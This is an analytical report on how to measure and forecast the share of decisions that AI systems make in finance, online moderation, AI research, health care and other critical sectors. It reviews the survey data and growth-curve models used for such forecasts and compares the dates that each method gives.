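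One of the more careful official estimates covers only the fastest part of this activity. In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) studied trading in 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013. One method counted trading by firms whose main business is high-frequency trading. The other counted trading by any firm, including investment banks, that often changed or cancelled its orders in a stock within a tenth of a second.

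| Share of activity that was high-frequency | By type of firm | By speed of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Whether machines made most of the decisions in these markets in 2013 therefore depends on whether we count orders or completed trades as decisions. Orders outnumber trades because algorithms place and withdraw many orders that are never filled. The number of orders may be a reasonable measure for studying market stability, since a sudden withdrawal of orders can leave a market with nobody to trade with. Value traded is better for tracking where money ends up.

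The share was lower in currency markets, though it was defined differently. The Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements, in *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), estimated that execution algorithms accounted for 10–20% of global spot trading in foreign exchange. These programs carry out a large order that somebody has already decided to place, often by splitting it into smaller pieces. The estimate excludes other algorithms, such as those banks use to set the prices they quote.

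These figures are too old to serve as today's baseline, and they appear to conflict with what financial firms say now. 凤凰网, citing a *Financial Times* report of November 2026, wrote that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own. The conflict mostly disappears if the firms mean newer AI systems choosing what to buy, and the official estimates cover any software choosing how to buy it. A forecaster would have evidence for putting the AI share of trading decisions near zero under the first definition and above half under the second.

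### Consumers who ask chatbots about money

The study of chatbot conversations by Bilal and colleagues comes closer to observing delegation as it happens. A data company recruited 2,499 volunteers in the United States and 3,805 in India and paid them for their ChatGPT and Gemini histories from August to October 2025. The researchers divided the histories into single-topic sub-conversations and used a trained classifier and a list of financial terms to identify those about financial services. These made up 5.1% of sub-conversations in the US (roughly 14,900) and 6.3% in India (roughly 13,400).

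A second classifier identified what the user wanted, and the researchers sorted these intents into three levels of authority. At the *inform* level, the AI gives information or explanations. At the *shape* level, it gives analysis or advice, for example on which mortgage is best. At the *act* level, the user asks it to carry out a task. A sub-conversation could have several intents, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

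| Level of authority | US | India |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| of which the AI has some freedom to decide | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all requests at the *act* level were instructions with the details already fixed, such as a request to transfer £500 to a named person. The user has already made the decision and the AI only has to carry it out, so these are not delegated decisions in the sense used here. The share of requests that do delegate a decision, such as finding the best savings account and moving the user's money into it, rounds to zero in both countries.

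The exact percentages are unreliable because 0.3% in the US is only about 45 sub-conversations, and 0.1% in India is only about 13. The researchers had so few real examples of people asking the AI to act that they added 600 artificial conversations written by a language model to the training data. Artificial conversations made up 96% of the classifier's training examples of delegated decisions. Real people may phrase such requests differently, so the classifier could miss some. A few dozen false positives could also account for much of the total. Across all intents, the classifier scored 70.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines how often its labels are right with how many true cases it finds.

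It is also somewhat unclear what the few requests concerned. Bilal and colleagues describe almost all of them as budgeting and tracking tasks, but their breakdown by product links 62% of the American instructions to payments and transfers and only 31% to budgeting. The difference matters because moving money is a much larger step than recording where it went.

It seems safe to conclude that people rarely delegated financial decisions to chatbots in late 2025. If anything, the sample should have favoured delegation, because 58% of the American participants and 89% of the Indian ones were aged 18 to 34. But the low figure may partly reflect chatbots' lack of access to bank accounts, and it could rise quickly once they have it. The data also exclude people who delegate without using a chatbot. Someone who leaves their savings to an automated investment service has delegated far more than most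 of these users, but would appear in the study only if they asked a chatbot about it.

### Content moderation in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced a rare public dataset of individual decisions. Online platforms that remove or restrict a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements to the European Commission's Transparency Database. Each entry records whether automated tools detected the content, and whether the decision to restrict it was fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

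Anyone can use these labels to calculate the automated share for any platform and month. A removed post is also a good unit to count, because it is an outcome that its author can contest. But "automated" includes a simple list of banned words as well as a trained model, so the result is an upper limit on the share decided by AI. The "partially automated" label doesn't distinguish careful human approval from approval in name only.

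The largest gap is in the denominator, because the database covers restrictions but omits decisions to leave content alone. Suppose software checks a million posts, leaves 998,000 up, removes 1,000, and passes 1,000 to human moderators, who remove them all. The database would contain 2,000 decisions, half of them fully automated, although software alone settled 99.9% of the cases.

The platforms also label their own decisions. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, audited 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that a remarkable fraction of the records were inconsistent, and that X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies. A forecaster would do better to follow one platform over time than to pool them, because a platform that files very many records can dominate the total.

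Social media moderation is only marginally a critical sector, so these shares provide little evidence about hospitals or power grids. But a financial regulator could require the same three-way label on every refused loan, and a health ministry could require it on every rejected referral. Within months, each would have a measure of AI's share of decisions, at least for refusals.

### AI research at Anthropic

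The fastest measured rise is at Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that Claude "leads" went from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. The figures come from the company's R&D Automation Index, which has six levels, from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). Work that AI "leads" is at AL4. Pistillo and colleagues describe the level below, AL3 ("AI collaborates"), as work in which AI agents do large chunks under close human direction, while people still make the decisions and combine the results.

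Pistillo and colleagues, writing in November, still use the August figure of 26% for the share of work that AI leads. The share at AL3 or above is over 90%, which suggests that in nearly two thirds of the work AI does large parts but doesn't lead. A forecaster's baseline is therefore 26% or more than 90%, depending on the level chosen. The lower figure is much closer to a share of decisions because people make the decisions at AL3, though people also approve the work counted in the 26%.

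Anthropic rates its own work using its own models, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. This makes it practical to rate a great deal of work, but the models may judge differently from people. If Anthropic changed the rating model or its instructions between February and August, some of the rise could come from that change. An outside group could check this by having people rate a random sample of work from each month without knowing the month.

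Other figures from AI companies measure effort, not decisions. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of a human researcher, according to Pistillo and colleagues. By that measure, agents supply about 85% of the combined time (5.7 out of 6.7). But a manager with six assistants supplies only a seventh of the team's working time and may still make all of its important decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so people evidently determine when much of the work continues.

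The index is more useful as an early indicator of how fast delegation can rise at an organisation that wants it than as a baseline for critical sectors.

### Health care, government, energy, transport and defence

The other large critical sectors have no well-known equivalent figures for the AI share of decisions. Hospitals, ministries and grid operators may hold records that could be used to calculate it, so a forecaster should treat the share as unknown, not zero. General business surveys are little help, and DSIT's survey excluded three of these five sectors.

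In health care, AI products are easier to count than the decisions they make. The US Food and Drug Administration's public list of authorised medical devices that use AI has more than 1,000 entries. Most of these devices help a clinician read an image or a signal, but a few make a decision themselves. IDx-DR, authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and tells a clinic whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a clinician interpreting the image. The list doesn't include how many patients each device is used on, so it can't be used to calculate the share of decisions AI makes.

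In health insurance, Cigna's PxDx automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks. A forecaster would have no basis for extending that figure to medical claims in general, let alone to medical treatment.

US federal agencies' published inventories listed more than 1,700 AI use cases for 2024. This count has the same weakness as the Bank of England's, since a tool that summarises meetings counts as much as one that screens benefit claims. A better denominator would be formal decisions on individual cases, such as permits, benefits and tax assessments, because agencies already record those and would only need to add a field for who or what made each decision.

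The AI share in energy depends on whether automatic equipment counts as AI. Grid operators use automatic controls that adjust the output of power stations every few seconds, and protective relays that disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. By number, machines have made most of these decisions for decades. But nearly all of this equipment follows fixed rules, so the AI share in the same control room could be close to zero.

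In road transport, AI's share can be measured by distance travelled. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year. If driverless taxis covered a hypothetical 300 million of those miles, AI would account for about 0.01% of the driving. The share in one district of one city could be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Driving is only part of the transport sector, and air traffic control, railway signalling and decisions about which bridges to close would each need a separate count.

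The AI share is hardest to measure in defence, because armed forces have good reasons to keep such figures secret. One publicly known example of delegation is the Phalanx gun, which protects warships against missiles. Once the crew has switched it to automatic mode, it can detect, track and fire at a target without further human input. Each firing is then a machine decision, although a person chose the mode. A count of firings would not cover planning, logistics or the decision to go to war, and most people who ask about AI in defence presumably want to know about at least some of these.

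### Choosing a baseline

Forecasters who treat these percentages as the decision share for a whole sector can get widely different dates for AI reaching 50%, almost entirely because the percentages count different things. In the invented loan example, the ratio of AI decisions to human ones doubled every two years. At that rate, a baseline of 0.3% reaches 50% in about 17 years and a baseline of 2% in about 11. The 25% that IBM's chief executives estimated for their codifiable operational decisions gets there in about three years, while a baseline of 58%, the share of firms whose agents have some autonomy, is already past 50%.

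For finance, it would be sensible to choose one kind of decision, such as whether to approve a consumer loan, and ask a few large lenders how many of those decisions took effect last year without human review. Until then, a wide range for the baseline would reflect the uncertainty better than any single number in the table.

| Sector | Measure | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, UK | AI use cases with fully autonomous decision-making, 118 firms, 2024 (Bank of England) | 2% | The number of decisions in each use case; decisions made without AI |
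| Finance, UK | Firms with broadly autonomous agents, 105 firms, 2026 (DIGIT) | 2% | The size of the firms; the number of decisions; perhaps older automated systems |
| Finance | Firms whose agents have autonomy, Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 (CIO Dive) | About 58% | How much autonomy, and over what |
| Consumer finance | Financial sub-conversations in which users ask AI to act, 6,304 users, August–October 2025 (Bilal and colleagues) | 0.3% in the US, 0.1% in India | Delegation outside chatbots; nearly all of these users had already decided |
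| Share trading, EU | High-frequency share of value traded, 100 stocks, May 2013 (ESMA) | 24% or 43%, by method | Slower algorithms; who chose the investment; everything since 2013 |
| Currency trading | Execution algorithms' share of global spot trading, 2020 (Markets Committee) | 10–20% | Other algorithms; who decided to trade |
| Online platforms, EU | Content restrictions labelled fully automated (Transparency Database) | Differs by platform and month | Decisions to leave content up; whether the software is AI |
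| AI research | Work that Claude leads at Anthropic, August 2026 (Pistillo and colleagues) | 26% | Other companies; human approval of the work; outside checks on the ratings |
| Health care, US | Authorised devices that use AI | More than 1,000 devices, no decision share | How often clinics use them; who decides |
| Government, US | AI use cases in federal inventories, 2024 | More than 1,700 use cases, no decision share | The number of decisions in each use case |
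| Energy | No established measure | Unknown | – |
| Transport | No established measure for the sector | Unknown | – |
| Defence | No established public measure | Unknown | – |

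## Forecasts made by asking executives and experts

No long data series exists for the share of decisions made by AI systems, so forecasters who want a figure for 2030 usually ask executives and experts for one. The answers depend on what those people can observe and on the exact wording of the question.

### Figures from firms that sell AI advice

IBM has described its two figures, 25% now and 48% by 2030, in different ways. In its press release, IBM applies both to operational decisions "where consistency and guardrails can be codified". *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), the full study from the IBM Institute for Business Value, applies them to operational decisions in general, and adds only that the decisions AI already makes are "often" codifiable, such as updating prices, allocating stock and rerouting shipments.

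If 40% of operational decisions are codifiable, as in the earlier illustration, the press release implies that AI will make 19% of a company's operational decisions by 2030, while the study implies 48%. IBM's description of its methods omits the survey question, so readers can't tell which version the executives had in mind. The subtitle of IBM's chart refers to decisions "by type", but the chart covers only operational ones. If the survey also asked about strategic decisions, those answers would matter a great deal to anyone forecasting when AI will make most decisions of all types.

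A chief executive also probably could not know the figure. The companies in the sample are large, with a median annual revenue or budget of $5.8 billion, and few are likely to record who or what made each operational decision. Most respondents presumably guessed both the baseline and the forecast. If the true baseline is 5%, the 48% forecast is probably unreliable too.

One of the study's case studies includes something closer to a count of decisions made by AI. Unipol, an Italian insurer, uses an AI platform to monitor its computer systems. Over two months the platform analysed more than 800 events and passed 538 to people, so it dealt with roughly a third itself. The example covers one company and one narrow kind of decision, and IBM chose it as a success story. But similar counts from a hundred insurers would be better evidence than 2,000 estimates from chief executives.

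The study also checks an earlier forecast by executives. In 2024, nearly half of the chief executives IBM surveyed expected growth to be the main objective of their investment in advanced AI by 2026. In 2026, only 10% said that it was. A change of definition may explain part of the gap, since "advanced AI" meant generative AI in the first survey and agentic AI in the second. IBM nevertheless concludes that the executives were too optimistic. They have since become more optimistic, with nearly three-quarters now expecting growth to be the main objective by 2030. These forecasts aren't about decision-making, so a forecaster can't use them to calculate how far to lower the 48%, but they are a reason to lower it, because the same kind of respondent was wrong about the same technology over a shorter period.

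Gartner discloses less than IBM. In a June 2025 press release, it forecast that agentic AI would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from 0% in 2024, but the release gives no method for either number. Gartner cites only one poll there, which was about investment in agentic AI. Of the 3,412 Gartner webinar attendees polled, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly and 42% said it had invested conservatively. Gartner refers its clients to a separate report for more detail.

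The 0% probably results from the definition, because Gartner counts only decisions made through agentic AI, which hardly any organisation used in 2024. This excludes trading algorithms and insurance software that acted without people long before then. The forecast is therefore about the spread of one technology, and a company that replaced an old automated system with an AI agent would raise Gartner's percentage without taking any decisions away from people.

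The forecast of "at least 15%" also has no probability attached and no upper limit, so outcomes of 16% and 60% would both make it correct. Gartner doesn't explain how to measure the outcome. In the rest of the press release, Gartner is fairly sceptical about agents. It predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, and estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really do. Both predictions could be correct, but the 15% would have to come from the projects that aren't cancelled.

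Gartner's forecasts for narrower sets of decisions are much higher. *Agentic AI Will Autonomously Resolve 80% of Common Customer Service Issues* (2025) forecasts that level for 2029, a year after Gartner's 15% forecast for a broader set of decisions. The 80% figure is high largely because it covers only common issues, which are usually the easiest to automate.

Gartner predicts that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require explainable AI and human-in-the-loop mechanisms for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. Gartner describes these mechanisms as keeping people in charge of exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, which would let software decide the ordinary ones. The prediction is therefore compatible with almost any share of decisions made "without human intervention", whereas requiring a person to approve every case would put that share close to zero at those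 agencies.

Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. IBM sells AI systems and consulting, and in its study it advises chief executives to give AI more authority where controls have been shown to work. Gartner sells research and advice to companies that buy technology. Both therefore have a reason to publish striking numbers, although this doesn't necessarily bias Gartner toward high ones, since clients who fear wasting money on a failed project also need advice. Neither firm has published enough information for outsiders to check its numbers.

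### How much the wording matters

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked thousands of technologists, business people, researchers and activists whether, by 2035, developers would design AI-powered systems so that people could "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" in their own lives. Of the 540 people who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes, according to Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023).

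This result does not show that most experts expect AI to make most decisions by 2035. Someone who expected AI to make very few decisions could still vote no because they thought companies would make their products' settings hard to change, and someone who expected AI to make 90% of decisions could vote yes if they thought each one would be easy to overrule. Paul Jones, an information scientist who took part, described a case between the two, in which people can override a search engine's defaults but almost never do.

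The question also fits critical sectors poorly because it was about technology-aided decisions in people's own lives. Those would include choosing a route home but not obviously a grid operator's choice of which district loses power. A common reason for voting no was that the companies and governments running these systems have little incentive to give control to users. Many respondents weren't worried about machines taking control from people in general. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University wrote that in 2035 the question would be which humans are in control. Similarly, at Cigna, the people who wrote the software's list gained control over denials at the expense of the doctors who signed them.

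The 540 respondents chose to take part, and Elon University calls the exercise a "nonscientific canvassing". The margin of error of about four percentage points that a random sample of this size would have therefore doesn't apply, and the split isn't a reliable estimate of what experts in general believed, even in 2022. The written answers are more useful than the percentages, and the organisers say they asked the question to collect such answers.

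The clearest evidence on the effect of wording comes from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, which drew 352 responses from researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Most respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do each one better and more cheaply than people.

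The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people within 45 years, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every occupation within 122 years, which the paper's abstract rounds to 120. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 77 years later.

The gap has persisted in every edition since. The 2023 edition, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was the largest. The latest, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026.

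| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance that AI can do all tasks | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers' forecast date for all tasks moved two years earlier, while their date for all occupations moved 26 years later. Citing only one of these forecasts, a journalist could have reported that researchers had become either slightly more optimistic about AI's progress or much less optimistic.

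Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers will let them do. Some respondents may have imagined real job losses anyway. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2026) reports that the researchers who ran the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definitions and wording may contribute.

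Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got a response rate of 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect anything respondents learned from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

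Asking for a year instead of a probability changes the forecast. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both questions concern the same beliefs, but Grace and colleagues found that the answers differed for every event. They had no good evidence about which form was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

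The forecast also depends on who is surveyed. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined date for all tasks that was 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those from North American universities. Surveying a different mix of people could therefore move the overall date by decades, even if nobody's beliefs changed.

A single date can also conceal disagreement. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. In a hypothetical extreme case where half the respondents are certain of 2030 and half of 2080, the average would stay at 50% for five decades, and a "50% date" of 2030 would misrepresent half the group.

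Researchers running a survey about decisions could test for the same problem by asking half the respondents when AI will make most consumer lending decisions, and the other half when people will make fewer than half of them. The two questions have the same answer as long as either AI or a person makes every decision. If the two groups gave dates 20 years apart, nobody should quote either date alone.

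### Questions that someone can settle

Some forecasting projects avoid part of this trouble by fixing resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding what turned out to be true. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces one such project, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP. Every month, LEAP asks computer scientists, economists, technology workers, and forecasters with strong track records about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects.

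One LEAP question concerned the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, so the forecast for the end of 2030 had come true about five years early. Everyone could quickly see that the experts were badly wrong, but if Gartner's 15% forecast is equally wrong, people may never find out.

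Adoption questions work best when companies already record the relevant numbers. LEAP has asked what share of American ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles will provide, which is close to asking what share of decisions AI will make in one small part of transport. Ride-hailing companies record every trip, and there is little doubt about whether a person was driving. Most decisions in a hospital or ministry have no comparable records, so someone would need to collect the data before a similar question could be used there.

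LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 included a question closer to decision-making in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes it as a question on how AI will affect people's ability to make difficult decisions. That concerns human skill rather than who makes the decisions. Doctors could become worse at hard diagnoses because they rely on AI advice, and still make every diagnosis themselves.

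The same survey suggests a way to forecast outcomes that no dataset can settle. Its panellists forecast whether most of the panel would come to agree that AGI exists. A similar rule could work for decision-making. Each year, a named group of auditors would examine a random sample of decisions in one sector and vote on who had effectively made them. This would settle the forecast, but forecasters would partly be predicting how the auditors think, which is a real drawback.

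The best-known AI questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, are about capability. To count as the "first general AI system" in one of them, a system has to pass a long conversational test against expert judges, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on sets of knowledge and programming questions. A system could meet all these criteria in a laboratory before any bank or hospital had given it authority over anything. A forecaster using a date from that question would still need to add the time organisations take to delegate.

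The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, meaning jobs done mainly by thinking. It also estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of these jobs and actually doing half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten.

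Adding the two median estimates gives roughly 2044, although medians don't strictly add this way. The chance of an early date depends on whether the two parts of the forecast are related. The writer gives a 25% chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2027. If the parts were independent, the chance of AI arriving by then and the gap being under three years would be about 6%. But the writer suggests that very capable AI might organise its own spread through the economy. If AI that arrives early is also more likely to be that capable, the chance would be higher than 6%.

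The main evidence for the gap is that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and that AI has spread faster so far. The forecast is one person's judgement, and it concerns jobs rather than decisions. AI could do half of all office jobs while the people in the other half made every important decision. But because the forecast has separate parts, a reader who thinks hospitals will take 25 years rather than ten can change that number and keep the rest.

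### What people know that a curve doesn't

Asking the people involved is most valuable for near-term plans, because they know about things that a curve fitted to past data can't include, such as a law that a ministry is drafting or a contract that a bank signed last week. In the Bank of England's survey, for example, firms reported whether they planned to use agents for specific purposes within the next year. IBM's study reports that 65% of executives are planning or introducing AI-led autonomy in demand forecasting, and 61% in managing stock levels. An executive can answer such questions from a budget, which is much easier than estimating what percentage of all operational decisions AI will make in 2030.

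Executives and experts can also describe limits that aren't yet visible in the data. The IBM Institute for Business Value names regulatory filings, disclosures to investors and sensitive legal judgements as areas where AI agents shouldn't make decisions. If most executives agree, AI's share of decisions has a ceiling below 100%, even in companies that are keen on AI. In early data, a curve heading for a ceiling of 60% can look almost the same as one heading for 100%, so a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other sources.

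In some sectors, asking experts is nearly the only way to make a forecast. Armed forces keep most of their records secret, but people who work in national security can give general views without revealing those records. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners about the opportunities and risks of deploying advanced AI in areas including military, cybersecurity and intelligence work.

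Experts can also compare sectors that have no common measure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 272 experts rated how exposed 14 sectors are to harm from AI. They used the Delphi method, giving anonymous ratings over three rounds and revising them between rounds after seeing each other's reasons. They rated information and national security as the most exposed, closely followed by finance and insurance. These ratings can't be used as estimates of the share of decisions AI makes, since a sector might be exposed because one AI system makes a few very dangerous decisions. But experts could use the same method to rank sectors by how much authority AI already has.

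Experts often predict badly, which is the case against relying on such judgements. Grace and colleagues cite a long-term study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation at predicting political outcomes. They also cite evidence that combining many people's predictions gives much better results than picking one person's at random. But combining only removes errors that differ from person to person. Suppose 2,000 chief executives give answers that typically vary by 20 points around a shared belief. Their average will probably be within a point of that belief. If the belief is 15 points too high because they have all heard the same sales pitches, surveying another 2,000 won't correct it.

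There is also no simple way to correct these forecasts. LEAP's experts underestimated AI's performance on a programming test, while IBM's chief executives overestimated what AI would be doing for their companies. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that experts who have underestimated what AI can do are also underestimating how soon organisations will let it make decisions. Scoring the same people on both kinds of question would be a better check, and earlier adoption forecasts offer some evidence on the second kind.

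A survey could learn more from executives by asking narrower questions about their own companies. For example, a lender's head of credit could look up how many of last year's consumer loan decisions took effect before any employee opened the file. She could then give low, middle and high estimates for 2030, with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, that the true figure will be lower. The lender's records would confirm the first number immediately and show in early 2031 how accurate the forecast was.

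## Turning a share into a date with a growth curve

Suppose the lender's head of credit finds that AI made 10% of last year's loan decisions and expects it to make 20% in four years. To estimate when the share will reach 50%, a forecaster has to assume how it will change after reaching 20%. A widely used assumption comes from research on how new technologies replace old ones.

### The substitution model

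In *A simple substitution model of technological change*, Fisher and Pry (1971) treated many technical advances as competition between two ways of meeting the same need, such as margarine and butter. They assumed that the new way often replaces the old one completely, and that the percentage growth rate of its share is proportional to the share the old way still holds, so this rate falls as the replacement proceeds.

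The same model can be built from counts of decisions. Let A be the number of decisions AI makes in a year and H the number people make. If A grows at one constant rate and H grows or shrinks at another, the ratio A/H also changes at a constant rate. Call that rate k, the difference between the two. With A₀ and H₀ as the starting numbers, the ratio after t years is

A/H = (A₀/H₀) × e^(kt)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns this curve into a straight line:

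ln(A/H) = ln(A₀/H₀) + kt

Statisticians call the left-hand side the log-odds. It is negative while people make most of the decisions, zero when AI and people make equally many, and positive after that. The wait until 50% is therefore the starting gap divided by k:

wait = ln(H₀/A₀) / k

At the lender, people make nine decisions for every one by AI, and ln 9 is 2.20. Four years later, they would make four for every one, and ln 4 is 1.39. The gap shrinks by 0.81 in four years, so k is about 0.20 a year. At that rate, the whole gap closes 10.8 years from the start. A k of 0.20 means the ratio of AI decisions to human ones grows by about 22% a year. In the earlier loan example, where the ratio doubled every two years, k was 0.35.

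If s is the AI share, A/(A + H), then under the equations above it rises by k × s × (1 − s) a year. Dividing by s gives its percentage growth, k × (1 − s), as Fisher and Pry assumed. While s is small, the share grows almost exponentially. It rises fastest at 50%, where a k of 0.20 adds about five percentage points a year.

Fisher and Pry found that their formula fitted data on a wide variety of substitutions "remarkably well". This is decent evidence about technologies that did replace older ones, but weaker evidence about a technology that still has only a 10% share, because one that stalled there would be unlikely to appear in a list of substitutions.

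Decisions also differ from margarine in a way that matters for the model, because AI can make decisions that nobody made before, such as checking every payment instead of a sample. Suppose a bank's staff keep checking 9,000 payments a year, while AI's checks start at 1,000 a year and grow by 22% annually. AI's share of the checks passes 50% after just over 11 years, even though the staff still make as many decisions as before.

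It is also unclear why k should stay constant. In a market, firms that profit from a technology can reinvest in more capacity, so each technology grows in proportion to its size. But a hospital that lets software assign rooms doesn't gain the capacity to let software discharge patients. Imitation is a more plausible mechanism for decisions. Organisations that haven't delegated a decision copy those that have, and the number of opportunities to copy depends on the size of both groups. Even so, a court ruling or a cheap new product could suddenly change k.

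### Five curves through the same two points

Fisher and Pry's curve is usually called the logistic curve. Forecasters also use four others, including the Gompertz curve, which comes from an actuary's 1825 work on death rates, and the Bass curve, which comes from a 1969 model of how consumers take up new products. In the table, s is the AI share, and g, k, c, a and b are constants that the forecaster has to estimate.

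| Curve | Rise in the share per year | Assumption | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | g | AI gains the same number of percentage points every year | Passes 100% |
| Exponential | g × s | The share grows by the same percentage every year | Passes 100% one doubling after it reaches 50% |
| Logistic | k × s × (1 − s) | The ratio of AI to human decisions grows by the same percentage every year | Cannot start at 0%; must slow down after 50% exactly as it sped up before |
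| Gompertz | c × s × ln(1/s) | The share's percentage growth itself shrinks by the same fraction every year | Cannot start at 0%; takes very long to finish |
| Bass | (a + b × s) × (1 − s) | Some organisations delegate on their own initiative (a) and others copy them (b) | Needs a year when the share was zero, and enough data to separate a from b |

The last three curves level off at 100% as written here. A forecaster who expects a lower ceiling can scale them down, but then has to estimate the ceiling too.

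All five curves can pass through the lender's two figures. The next table places those figures at the start of 2027 and 2031. The Bass curve also requires an assumption, which is that the lender's AI share was zero at the start of 2017.

| Curve | Reaches 50% in | Reaches 90% in |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2036 | 2039 |
| Logistic | 2037 | 2048 |
| Bass | 2038 | 2050 |
| Gompertz | 2040 | 2061 |
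| Straight line | 2043 | 2059 |

The dates are seven years apart for 50% and 22 years apart for 90%. The Bass date also depends on the year when the share is assumed to be zero. If the lender's share was zero in 2022 instead of 2017, the crossing moves from 2038 to 2041, because imitation accounts for less of the growth when the start is quicker.

An exponential curve is hard to defend for a share, because a share can't exceed 100%. It is still tempting to use one, because the early data look much the same either way. A logistic share that has reached 10% is still growing at 90% of its initial percentage growth rate, and few annual datasets are precise enough to show the difference. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks its own exponential trends are unlikely to turn out to be S-curves, since they haven't flattened so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence for this, even for trends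 with no fixed upper limit.

The choice of curve matters even more when the last figure is far from the threshold. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) starts from an estimate of roughly 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and a scenario of one billion in 2050, when the United Nations expects 9.66 billion people. Between those years, it uses the shape of a Morgan Stanley scenario for the United States, in which growth slows to about 10% a year by the late 2040s.

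With these inputs, the date when robots would equal people in number depends heavily on the growth assumed after 2050. If the ratio of robots to people kept growing at its average rate for 2025–2050, the date would be about 2055. If the number of robots instead grew by 10% a year, it would be in the early 2070s. If the world added the same number of robots each year as at the end of the scenario, it would be roughly 2150.

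Zaccone and colleagues use a more elaborate growth equation that includes exponential growth as a special case, and also conclude that the crossing dates are "strongly scenario-dependent". They hold the growth parameters constant within each scenario but acknowledge that costs, regulation and technology could change them.

### Gartner's figures: starting from zero

Gartner's figures for the share of day-to-day work decisions made by AI are 0% in 2024 and 15% in 2028. A straight line through them rises 3.75 percentage points a year and reaches 50% in 2037.

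A logistic curve cannot pass through 0%, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. The forecaster has to replace 0% with a small positive number, and the crossing date depends heavily on the number chosen.

| Assumed share in 2024 | Rise in log-odds per year | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 | Mid-2030 |
| 0.5% | 0.89 | End of 2029 |
| 0.1% | 1.29 | Spring 2029 |
| 0.01% | 1.87 | Late 2028 |

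A lower AI share in 2024 leads to an earlier projected takeover, which seems backwards. Every curve in the table has to reach 15% in 2028, so a lower start requires a steeper climb, which the formula then continues past 2028. The 2024 share is the number Gartner had least reason to estimate carefully, since it makes no practical difference whether agents made one decision in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Yet it moves the logistic date by several months. With the straight line, starting at 0.5% instead of zero delays the crossing by only four months.

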